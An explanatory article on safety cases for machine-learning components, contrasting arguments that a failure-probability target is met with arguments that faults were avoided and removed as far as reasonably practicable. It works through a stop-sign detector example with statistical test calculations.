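# Complementary assurance arguments: showing that faults were avoided and removed as far as reasonably practicable, as well as that failure targets are met

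## What are the two branches of a safety argument?

An assurance case is a documented, reviewable argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When that property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automated review of assurance cases, lists security cases and reliability cases as other kinds. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers, health services and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since taken them up. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also made safety cases part of their safety frameworks.

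A safety case for a system that contains software or machine learning can include two claims. One is that the probability of dangerous failure is below a set target. The other is that the developers avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable, a phrase from British safety law that roughly means until further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In 2021, Michael Kläs and four colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, proposed arguing both claims in the safety case for an AI component, each in its own branch. The quantitative branch covers the failure target, and the fault-avoidance branch covers the developers' efforts to avoid and remove faults.

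### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of an assurance case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is factual material, such as test results or design documents. The argument is the reasoning that justifies the step from evidence to claim. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to confirm or refute, so the case breaks it down into sub-claims until evidence can settle each of the lowest ones.

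Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs give an everyday example in an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. A product is safe if its makers have the electrical hazard under control. This requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. The argument then needs a measurement or a document as evidence that the insulation is adequate. It also depends on assumptions, for instance that currents stay below a certain level or that the user has some experience. Whoever makes the argument has to state these assumptions openly, because the conclusion may not hold if one of them is false.

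*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence for AI systems into kinds that include behavioural tests, benchmark comparisons, quantitative risk models, expert judgement and explanations of how a model works inside. None of this evidence supports a claim until somebody writes down why it bears on that claim, and people sometimes skip this step. Feakins and colleagues point to a template for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

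### Faults, failures and chance

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, the follow-up to the 2021 proposal. A vehicle has to stop at every junction that has a stop sign, and a machine-learning component decides whether a camera image contains one. The component is intended for use on public streets in Germany. These are its target application scope, meaning the conditions of use for which its developers specified and tested it.

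The failure that matters here is when the component reports no stop sign, without a warning, although one is present. A miss with a warning does not count, because the vehicle can then slow down or ask the driver to take over. Reporting a stop sign where there is none does not count either. Even a miss without a warning does not necessarily send the vehicle across the junction, because the vehicle may combine the camera with other sources of information.

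Engineers distinguish a failure, such as missing a stop sign, from the fault that causes it. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, such as a coding error or a gap in the training data, and it can lie dormant for years. Suppose the training images for the stop-sign component include hardly any signs half hidden by foliage. That gap is a fault from the day someone assembles the data, but it causes a failure only if a vehicle later meets such a sign and the component misses it.

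Faults also differ in how they cause failures. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the basic standard on safety functions in electrical and programmable equipment. The IEC defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware (quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). According to the entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, a systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Replacing a corroded relay with a new one of the same type fixes the problem, but a fresh copy of a faulty program contains the same fault and will fail on the same input.

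Safety standards therefore treat every software fault as systematic, as Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. As a result, engineers apply IEC 61508's target failure probabilities for safety functions only to random hardware faults. For software, they choose development and checking methods from tables, with stricter demands where the risk is higher. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call it an apparent oddity that the software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function, yet nobody has to demonstrate that the software meets it. A note to the standard, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, gives the IEC's reason. The events that lead to systematic failures "cannot easily be predicted", so engineers cannot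 estimate their rate accurately.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, had already argued that the word "systematic" misleads people on this point. It describes how a fault shows itself, which is deterministic because the same circumstances cause the same failure every time. But users care about when the next failure will happen, and nobody knows when the circumstances that trigger it will next occur.

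For example, let F be the set of all images of stop signs that the stop-sign component misses without a warning. F is fixed, so the component will miss any image from F every time. Which image the camera takes next depends on the road, the weather and the traffic, so there is some probability that it will be in F. This is the component's probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an approach to a stop sign. Cutting back the hedges would lower this probability without any change to the software. The probability therefore depends on where the software is used, as well as on the software itself. Littlewood notes that the reliability of an operating system can likewise differ greatly from one site to another.

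The number of faults is a poor guide to this probability. Littlewood reproduces 1984 figures on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood has the stronger argument on whether software has a failure probability at all. The IEC note, which concerns accuracy, still has some force because an estimate is only as good as the sample of situations behind it. The case for estimating is stronger for machine learning than for ordinary software because, according to Kläs and colleagues, systematic faults very probably remain in machine learning components, and engineers have sophisticated techniques for estimating how often those faults will become active.

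### Four ways of dealing with faults

Developers can keep faults out of a system (avoidance), find and correct the ones that got in (removal), prevent a remaining fault from causing a failure (tolerance), or estimate how many faults remain and what they will do (forecasting). Avižienis and colleagues call keeping faults out "prevention" and use "fault avoidance" for prevention and removal together, which are what the fault-avoidance branch covers. They also explain why no single method is enough. People make mistakes even under good development rules, so someone has to look for faults, but the search misses some and a correction can introduce a new one.

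| Way of dealing with faults | Example in the stop-sign component | Branch it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Collect images of overgrown and snow-covered signs before training begins | Fault-avoidance |
| Removal | Study the signs that the model misses during development, then retrain it | Fault-avoidance |
| Tolerance | Flag doubtful images so that the vehicle slows down | Both |
| Forecasting | Count the misses on a fresh, representative sample of images | Quantitative |

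Avoidance and removal help a component meet its failure target, but, as Kläs and colleagues point out, they do not provide evidence about how often the remaining faults will become active. When developers run the component on a batch of images, they are removing faults if they examine the misses and retrain, and forecasting if they only count the misses on images that played no part in development. The same images cannot serve both purposes, because a model that developers have corrected on one set of images will tend to do better on that set than on the road.

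Fault tolerance is harder to assign to one branch. Adler and Klaes deal with it before the argument splits. They say developers should show that conventional software could hardly replace the machine-learning model, and then that they have reduced the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks. This is the same reasoning as in the fault-avoidance branch. Kläs and colleagues also let warnings lower the failure figure, because a miss with a warning is not a dangerous failure in their example. The two treatments are compatible, since careless developers might have left out a warning mechanism, and including one also changes the failure figure.

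### The 2021 proposal

The Fraunhofer group's work began with dissatisfaction at how people were writing assurance cases for AI. Many writers took a list of known concerns about machine learning and showed how the developers had dealt with each. In 2020, for example, Schwalbe and colleagues argued from the weaknesses they saw in deep neural networks: their black-box nature, performance problems, incorrect internal logic and instability. Such a list is hard to show to be complete, and dealing with every item on it does not address any concerns that are missing. The approach is still used, for example in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and Roessner, 2024), which supports the safety argument by systematically demonstrating the absence of such concerns.

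The group also complained that writers of assurance cases could not use low-level metrics to show that a component was sufficiently safe. One such metric is neuron coverage, roughly the share of a neural network's artificial neurons that the test inputs activate. No one knew from practical experience or experiment whether 90 percent coverage, for example, was enough for a given application, or what figure would be.

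Kläs and his co-authors suspected a common cause. Every safety case depends on a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for when people may accept the remaining risk, and they thought writers were either leaving the criterion unstated or mixing several. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) asks engineers to write such criteria into the safety requirements of the whole system, and suggests taking them from comparable systems, existing standards or the views of stakeholders. But it does not define "sufficiently safe" for the AI component, as Adler and Kläs note in their KAN article.

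The remedy was to put the criteria at the top of the argument, where a reviewer cannot miss them. The top claim is that the AI component is sufficiently safe. Directly below it are two claims, that the safety risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that the component meets a quantitative safety target. The writers argue each claim independently across the relevant phases of the component's life, from specification to operation. In the original example, a mobile robot has to judge whether a person is giving way to it, and the quantitative claim was that the AI must not falsely detect a go-ahead in more than one of N cases. For the stop-sign component, the corresponding claim is that the probability of a miss without a warning is below a set limit, at a stated confidence level. The fault-avoidance claim has no such number. To support it, the writers have to show that no further safety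 measure was available at a reasonable cost.

Under IEC 61508, engineers used a numerical failure target for hardware and a set of methods for software. Under the 2021 proposal, they would use a numerical target and also give an account of their methods for the same component. Data scientists produce much of the evidence for both, but they seldom know the tools that safety engineers use. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for building these arguments in Python and Jupyter Notebook, which data scientists use every day.

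The wording of the fault-avoidance claim has changed since 2021. The claim was originally that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In 2022, Kläs and colleagues wrote of avoiding and removing faults as far as reasonably practicable, while Adler and Klaes wrote of reducing the probabilities of critical failures to the same extent. These claims differ slightly. For example, a warning mechanism lowers the risk without removing any faults, so it clearly counts under the 2021 wording, but it is doubtful whether it counts under a strict reading of the wording about faults.

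The split largely resolves the complaint about metrics. The quantitative branch has to show that the component is safe enough, so neuron coverage need only help to show whether more testing would still have been worth its cost. The split reduces the problem of incomplete lists but does not remove it. A statistical test will count failures from causes that nobody listed, provided that the test images represent the roads where the vehicle will drive. In the fault-avoidance branch, a list of lifecycle phases replaces the list of concerns. Reviewers can check a few phases for completeness far more easily, but somebody still has to choose the right measures within each phase.

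Kläs and his co-authors expected criticism of both branches. Critics could object that engineers know too little about which fault-avoidance measures work and in what combination, and that the quantitative branch lacks practical experience and empirical evidence. In response, Kläs and his co-authors recommended that developers collect data from systems in operation and check the reasoning against it, building up knowledge over time that could be incorporated into safety standards for AI.

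## How is it shown that a failure target is met?

In the stop-sign example the target is 0.002, so the component may miss at most two stop signs in a thousand without giving a warning. Kläs and colleagues chose that figure for illustration. In a real safety case, developers would have to derive the target from a decision about how much risk people will accept from the whole vehicle.

### Where targets come from

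*An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a poster by Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues about the same method, lists minimum endogenous mortality, GAMAB and positive risk balance as criteria for that decision.

Minimum endogenous mortality is a criterion based on the risk of death that people already face from technology, including work, machines, transport and sport. German engineers apply it to transport systems, as Haugen and Rausand explain in *Risk acceptance criteria*. In developed countries this risk is lowest for children aged 5 to 15, for whom it is taken to be 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new transport system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. For somebody who spends 500 hours a year in the system, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

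The French criterion GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), compares a new transport system with an equivalent existing one. "Globally" means that the new system may be worse in some situations as long as its overall risk is no higher. According to *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014), European railway rules also let operators accept a risk by comparison with a similar system. For a technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophe, those rules also offer a fixed figure, and the operator need not reduce the risk further if the failure occurs at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. GAMAB is of little help for a system without a predecessor, such as the mobile robot in the 2021 proposal.

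Positive risk balance uses human drivers for the comparison. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it as a lower risk of injury and death than in a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. BMW adopted this criterion for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, write the criterion as

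k × λ(system) < λ(human)

where λ is the number of injuries per hour of driving and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The condition has to hold separately for injuries of any severity, for severe or fatal ones, and for deaths. In their made-up example, people suffer 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours of manual driving, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. With a safety factor of 2, the automated system would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸.

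The target depends heavily on which drivers and roads go into λ(human), so two careful teams could derive quite different targets from the same criterion. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends using accident rates for the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, instead of a national average, and mentions the option of comparing the vehicle only with unimpaired drivers. Leaving out drunk drivers makes the target stricter. Werling and colleagues point out that restricting the system to easier roads can do the same, because people have fewer accidents there too. An average can also hide a shift of risk from the people in the car to pedestrians and cyclists.

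### From the vehicle to one component

All three criteria apply to people or whole systems, and none of them gives a number for a camera component. To get from one to the other, Werling and colleagues multiply along the chain of events that leads from a traffic situation to an injury:

injury rate = λₛ × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λₛ is how often the situation arises per hour, p_b is the probability that the vehicle behaves dangerously in it, p_c is the probability that a collision follows, and p_i is the probability that the collision injures somebody. Developers decide how much of the total injury rate to allot to this situation. They estimate λₛ from fleet data, p_c from approximate formulas or simulations, and p_i from accident statistics and crash simulations. Then they solve for p_b.

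Suppose, with invented figures, that a carmaker allows at most 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour from missed stop signs. The vehicle meets one stop sign an hour. When it fails to stop, it has a collision one time in 1,000, and one such collision in 100 causes a severe injury. The vehicle can therefore fail to stop at no more than 10⁻⁸ / (1 × 0.001 × 0.01) = 0.001 of the stop signs it meets. If it also consults a digital map that contains half of all stop signs, it fails to stop only when the camera component misses the sign and the map lacks it, so the component's target can be relaxed to 0.002.

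The last step assumes that the gaps in the map are independent of the camera's misses. If both are more common at newly built junctions, 0.002 is an underestimate.

The amount of testing needed can depend heavily on this assumption. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively, which gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many.

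But if a rare condition blinded all three sensors at once in 1 encounter out of 10,000, the true failure probability would be at least about nine times the estimate. The sample of 1,000 encounters would have roughly a 90 percent chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step to check for dependence between the sensors.

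### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes a randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at confidence level C that the failure probability is below p, testers need so many tests that a system as bad as p would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

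(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99 percent confidence, this gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.9999), or 46,050 tests. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the same arithmetic and gives a figure "of the order of 46,000 tests" without a failure. For risk models of a whole plant, where analysts want a best estimate, ONR says that 50 percent confidence may be enough. That takes about 7,000 tests (6,932 by the formula).

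The formula also works in reverse. If a sensor misses nobody in 1,000 encounters, its miss probability is below 0.0046 at 99 percent confidence. Werling and colleagues use about 0.001 for the same record because they average over the possible values of the true probability. This average suits a best estimate of the overall risk, but the upper bound is more than four times as high.

When p is small, 99 percent confidence requires about 4.6 / p tests, so a target ten times lower requires ten times as many.

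| Target (probability of failure on demand) | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence | Duration at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 32 days |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 9 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

Targets per hour raise the same difficulty. To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99 percent confidence, testers would have to run the system without a failure for 4.6 billion hours, or more than 500,000 years. Van Veen doubts whether tests would reveal failure rates of even 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. Showing that a vehicle meets BMW's made-up rate for human drivers, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, would take about 31 million hours of driving without such an injury, and a safety factor would add to that. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap", and it is their reason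 for testing components separately and calculating the vehicle's risk from the results.

ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best figure anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. The limit reflects the complexity of such systems as well as the number of tests involved.

The formula is valid only if the tests resemble real use. ONR wants testers to choose them at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs in operation. No test may influence another, so the system has to start every test in the same state. ONR also restricts the method to systems that act on demand, such as emergency shutdown systems, rather than those that control something continuously. If the system fails a test, the developers have to correct the fault and test the new version.

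Most of the work can go into meeting these conditions. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) describes tests of a nuclear plant system at EDF Energy. The tests showed with high confidence that the system's probability of failure was below 1 in 100. Showing this at 99 percent confidence takes only 459 failure-free tests, but the testing cost £50,000 to £70,000. The team needed three to six months to specify the tests and about six more to run and analyse them, and Covid restrictions stretched the project to about two years.

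Testers also need a way to tell whether the system passed each test, which ONR says can be difficult. For the stop-sign component, people have to label the images, and they make mistakes.

### The stop-sign calculation

The stop-sign component would need to process 4,601 images without a miss to show a miss probability below 0.002 at a confidence level of 0.9999. With a larger sample, it could miss some signs and still meet the target. Kläs and colleagues assume 100,000 images of stop signs on public streets in Germany. They need no images without stop signs, because only misses count.

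If the true miss probability were 0.002, the component would miss about 200 of these images on average. The number would vary between samples but would fall below 149 less than once in 10,000 samples. The component therefore passes if it misses fewer than 149 images.

**Use outside the scope.** So far the calculation assumes that nobody uses the component outside its target application scope. In practice a driver may cross into France, or Germany may introduce a new design of stop sign. Let f be the probability of a miss within the scope and o the probability that a use lies outside it. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. The probability P of a dangerous failure is then at most

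P = f(1 − o) + o

They set o at 0.0005. For P to stay at or below 0.002, f must be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. Uses outside the scope take up a quarter of the allowance, and such uses become more likely over time as streets, vehicles and signs change. If o exceeded 0.002, even a component that never missed a sign within its scope would fail to meet the target.

**Detecting misses during operation.** The next step brings in the warning mechanism. Let d be the share of misses within the scope that it catches. A dangerous failure within the scope now requires three things: the use lies within the scope, the component misses the sign, and no warning follows. Hence

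P = f(1 − o)(1 − d) + o

Kläs and colleagues have 1 − o − d where this formula has (1 − o)(1 − d), because they leave out a factor of 1 − o when they subtract the detected misses. The difference is too small to matter here. In their example, the mechanism catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5 percent. They use a lower bound of 0.30 for this rate, at a confidence level of 0.9999. They print the inequality for this bound the wrong way round but use the number correctly. With either formula, the limit on f rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021.

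The example is slightly inconsistent, because a component that missed 200 of the 100,000 images would fail even the relaxed limit of 0.0021, which allows only about 160 misses. If the lower bound on detection were calculated from 160 misses instead of 200, it would be slightly weaker, but the limit would still round to 0.0021.

The argument now depends on two statistical bounds, one for f and one for d. Each may be wrong with a probability of up to 0.0001, so both hold with a probability of at least 0.9998. Developers who want 0.9999 for the whole argument could calculate each bound at a confidence level of 0.99995. Alternatively, they could test the component with its warnings switched on and count only the misses without a warning. They would then need only one bound, and slightly more than 100 such misses in 100,000 images would be acceptable.

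**Detecting use outside the scope.** The vehicle can check by GPS whether it is in Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all uses outside the scope happen abroad and that GPS reveals 99 percent of those. The share e of out-of-scope uses that the vehicle detects is then 0.495, and

P = f(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − e)

The limit on f rises again, to 0.0025.

Researchers have also developed more advanced detectors, which statistically compare new images with those from development. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them but would not count them in the calculation. Developers have a representative sample of in-scope images, so they can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm. But out-of-scope images could show anything, so developers have no representative sample of them and cannot measure what share the detector catches. They can only compare detectors on particular datasets.

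If an image's label is wrong, testers may record a dangerous miss as a correct answer. To allow for this, Kläs and colleagues assume that 1 label in 1,000 is wrong and that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. For testing alone, this lowers the limit on the measured miss rate from 0.002 to 0.001, and the component must miss fewer than 64 images instead of 149. The number falls by more than half because random variation is proportionally larger when the expected count is smaller. Kläs and colleagues also considered leaving the problem to the fault-avoidance branch, where developers would argue that they had labelled the data as carefully as practicable. They decided against this because, in their experience, making label errors rare enough to ignore would usually require far more than is reasonably practicable.

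For the later steps, the 2022 paper subtracts 0.001 from each limit. The formula on the poster by Kläs and colleagues is stricter and gives no credit for warnings on wrongly labelled images. This seems right, because the developers measured the warning mechanism only on misses they knew about.

| Included in the calculation | Limit with perfect labels | Limit with 1 in 1,000 labels wrong (2022 paper) | Same, by the poster's formula |
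|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Also detection of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Also detection of use outside the scope | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |

### What is measured and what is estimated

Only f and d come from tests with a statistical confidence level. Developers can also estimate the rate of wrong labels from data, for example by having several people label the same images and seeing how often they disagree. Kläs and colleagues base the probability of use outside the scope on fleet data and expert judgement, and say that it can seldom come from statistics alone. The estimated effect of the GPS check also relies partly on expert judgement.

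The experts' estimates strongly affect what the test has to show. If the true probability of use outside the scope were 0.001 instead of 0.0005, the limit in the second row of the table would fall by a third, from 0.0015 to 0.0010. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. It is hard to see how anyone could check that an estimate is pessimistic enough for a confidence level of 0.9999.

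The sample of images can also be misleading. A camera takes many pictures as it approaches a stop sign, and if the component misses the sign in one picture, it will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the 100,000 images came from only 1,000 approaches, and the component either succeeded or failed on all 100 images of an approach. The test would then be equivalent to 1,000 independent trials. Even with no misses, they would show only that the miss probability is below about 0.009, more than four times the target. Kläs and colleagues mention this kind of correlation and biased data collection as threats, but they quantify only the threat from wrong labels.

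### Methods from 2025 and 2026

A single failure probability for all conditions can hide poor performance in some of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore estimate performance separately for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. They tested an object detector on a public collection of driving images. It found 65 percent of the people in the images, both overall and in clear weather by day, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They estimate the detection rate there at 25 percent rather than 23 percent because their Bayesian method starts with a neutral assumption equivalent to two extra observations.

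Twenty-two people is a small sample, and several of them may have been in the same image. But if the observations were independent, a detector with a true rate of 65 percent would find five or fewer in less than one in 10,000 samples of this size. The result already suggests that the detector is bad in fog, although Herd and colleagues treat this as a case where performance looks adequate and more data are needed. They say the result would justify either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data there.

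The separate estimates can be combined again, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In the experiment, this gave the same 65 percent, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty on the researchers' measure, because some situations were rare in the data. A carmaker could also change the weights before selling the vehicle in a foggier region. The drawback is that the developers of the stop-sign component would need at least 4,601 images from each of ten situations, including the rarest, to show a miss probability below 0.002 in each one at a confidence level of 0.9999.

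Some components estimate a quantity, such as a car's position in its lane, so developers need to know how large the error can be. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the component's output as the true value plus an error. With a bound on that error, engineers can check whether the car stays safe, given its known dynamics and controller, without modelling how the camera produces its images. Conformal prediction provides the bound. In its basic form, it uses the errors on a set of examples to find a value that the next error will exceed only with a chosen small probability, provided that the new situation comes from the same distribution as the examples. To reduce this probability to 1 in 10,000, developers need at least 9,999 examples, so this method also requires large samples.

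Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use Bayesian inference to calculate how likely software is to keep working without failure. The result depends on what the assessors believed before seeing the test results, so Salako and Muhammad take the worst result from a collection of possible starting beliefs.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) aims for much lower failure probabilities. It proposes that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. The developer would then have to certify that the neural network meets the limit within that range. For each image, the method adds random disturbances and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores to calculate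 how often the network would choose a wrong answer. This lets developers estimate probabilities too small to observe directly, but only if the curve is still accurate at extremes where they have no data.

The scores do not always follow a bell curve. In tests on language models with random typing errors in the input, they often failed a check for normality, and the formal guarantee does not hold when that happens. The estimates were still close. In one case the method estimated that 94.44 percent of results were correct, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 percent. But that difference of 0.17 percentage points is almost as large as the whole allowance in the stop-sign example, which was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

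Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, taken from aviation. To bound the average failure probability over many images, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can differ from the true average. They note that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence, developers would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, compared with 4.6 billion tests under the failure-free formula. They would also have to convert between units, because the 10⁻⁹ limit is a rate per hour and the method gives a probability per disturbed image.

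The certificate also doesn't cover errors the network makes on undisturbed images. Levy and Perl start from images that the network already classifies correctly and ask how often a disturbance changes the answer, so a pedestrian missed in an undisturbed image is not counted. Developers would have to count such misses separately on a representative sample, and the number of images would again limit how low a probability they could show.

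## Why is neither a met target nor best effort enough alone?

In the stop-sign example, the limit is just under 149 misses in 100,000 stop signs, so a component that misses 140 passes the test. Its developers may know how to halve that number in a week, but a safety case that consisted only of the quantitative branch would be complete without that work.

### Targets that are too easy

Kläs and his co-authors show how this can happen with a warning function. Suppose a machine's operators sometimes make an error that carries so little risk that nobody has ever fitted a warning against it. A company now develops an AI component that warns them. Kläs and colleagues observe that one could argue for such a warning even if it often failed to sound, because operators previously had none. Its target could then be far less demanding than is usual for safety functions. Even the lowest of the four safety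 integrity levels in IEC 61508 allows a failure on at most one demand in ten, according to the table in Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), *Software safety*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the target allows the warning to miss up to half of the errors and that the component misses 30 percent. A week of retraining on recordings the company already owns would cut this to 5 percent. If the company skips the retraining, it still meets the target but leaves operators with six times as many missed errors as necessary. In such cases, Kläs and colleagues want the developers to show both that they met the target and that they avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable. British regulators likewise hold that meeting a limit does not by itself fulfil the legal duty.

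Setting a stricter target would not make the fault-avoidance branch unnecessary. The company knows that 5 percent is achievable only because somebody looked into retraining, and that branch requires such an investigation. A regulator who set one figure in advance for all such products would have to guess what was achievable.

The example also depends on how operators behave. If they come to rely on the warning and take less care, a warning that often fails to sound could be worse than none. That would justify a stricter target, but only one strict enough to make the warning better than none.

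Targets can also become easy over time. Minimum endogenous mortality starts from a fixed death rate, and a positive risk balance changes only as human driving changes. If a component with a tenth of the failures went on sale at the same price, neither criterion would require anyone to use it. GAMAB is less vulnerable because a better system becomes the standard of comparison for its successors, but only once somebody has built it. What is reasonably practicable changes as soon as a better method is available at a reasonable cost, which is why Kläs and his co-authors thought in 2021 that the criterion suited a technology that was still changing. They rejected a fixed list of safety measures because progress would soon make it out of date.

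### Assumptions that more testing cannot check

The failure figure depends on assumptions about scope, sampling and labels, and collecting more images from the same source would not test them. If a carmaker had photographed signs only in summer, a million more summer photographs would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, conjectures that doubt about assumptions is harder to handle than weak evidence.

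*What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Peter Ladkin gives an example from ordinary software. Many 32-bit Unix systems store the time as a count of seconds that will overflow in 2038. No number of passed tests with today's date can show what such a system will do then. Testers who know about the problem can test with the later date. To find dependencies that nobody knows about, Ladkin suggests looking for code that normally never runs, tracing where clock values are used, and jamming the GPS signal to see what happens. A team that only had to produce a failure figure would have little reason to search for faults in these ways.

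### An invented example: partly covered signs

An average can hide a fault that the developers know about and could easily correct. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the stop-sign component misses 80 of 100,000 test images and all the labels are correct. The miss rate is 0.0008. At the earlier confidence level of 0.9999, the true rate is below about 0.0012, so the component meets the target of 0.002.

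Now suppose somebody looks at the 80 misses and finds that foliage or snow partly covers the sign in every one.

| Kind of sign | Images | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly covered | 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 |
| All | 100,000 | 80 | 0.0008 |

The component misses 8 percent of partly covered signs, which is 40 times the target. The risk falls mainly on people who use junctions with overgrown signs, and some of them may drive past the same sign every day. If a wet summer raised the share of covered signs from 1 percent to 3 percent, the overall miss rate would rise to 0.03 × 0.08 = 0.0024, and the component would no longer meet the target.

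The developers could probably fix this with little effort by photographing a few thousand covered signs and retraining the component. They should also have noticed the problem before the final test, because a development set of 20,000 images would contain about 200 covered signs and about 16 misses, all of the same kind. A developer who saw that pattern and did nothing could hardly claim to have removed faults as far as reasonably practicable, even though the component met its target.

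A stricter quantitative branch could deal with this by setting a separate target for each condition, like the separate estimates in *CUBICS*. That would work for covered signs, but all of the 4,601 images that the component must process without a miss would have to show them. A random sample would need about 460,000 stop signs to include that many covered ones, so the testers would probably collect covered signs deliberately. More importantly, somebody would first have to think of covered signs as a separate condition. People often find such conditions by studying failures, which is part of removing faults.

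If developers discover the pattern only in the final test, they can't ignore it and still defend the fault-avoidance claim. They would have to correct the fault and test the new version on fresh images, which adds to the cost of the correction.

### When best effort falls short

Developers may also do everything practicable and still have a component that is too dangerous to use. In 2021, Kläs and his co-authors gave the example of a state-of-the-art recogniser that, based on 2019 benchmark results, might get one stop sign in 200 wrong. That error rate, 0.005, is two and a half times the target in the stop-sign example. If all the errors were misses, a car that met one stop sign an hour for 500 hours a year would miss two or three a year. The figure reflects 2019 technology, but at any date the best available component may be inadequate for some applications.

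The component's developers could add another source of information, such as a digital map, or restrict the component to roads where it performs better. If neither was enough, they would have to keep it out of the vehicle. Their effort would not make the remaining risk acceptable to somebody at the junction.

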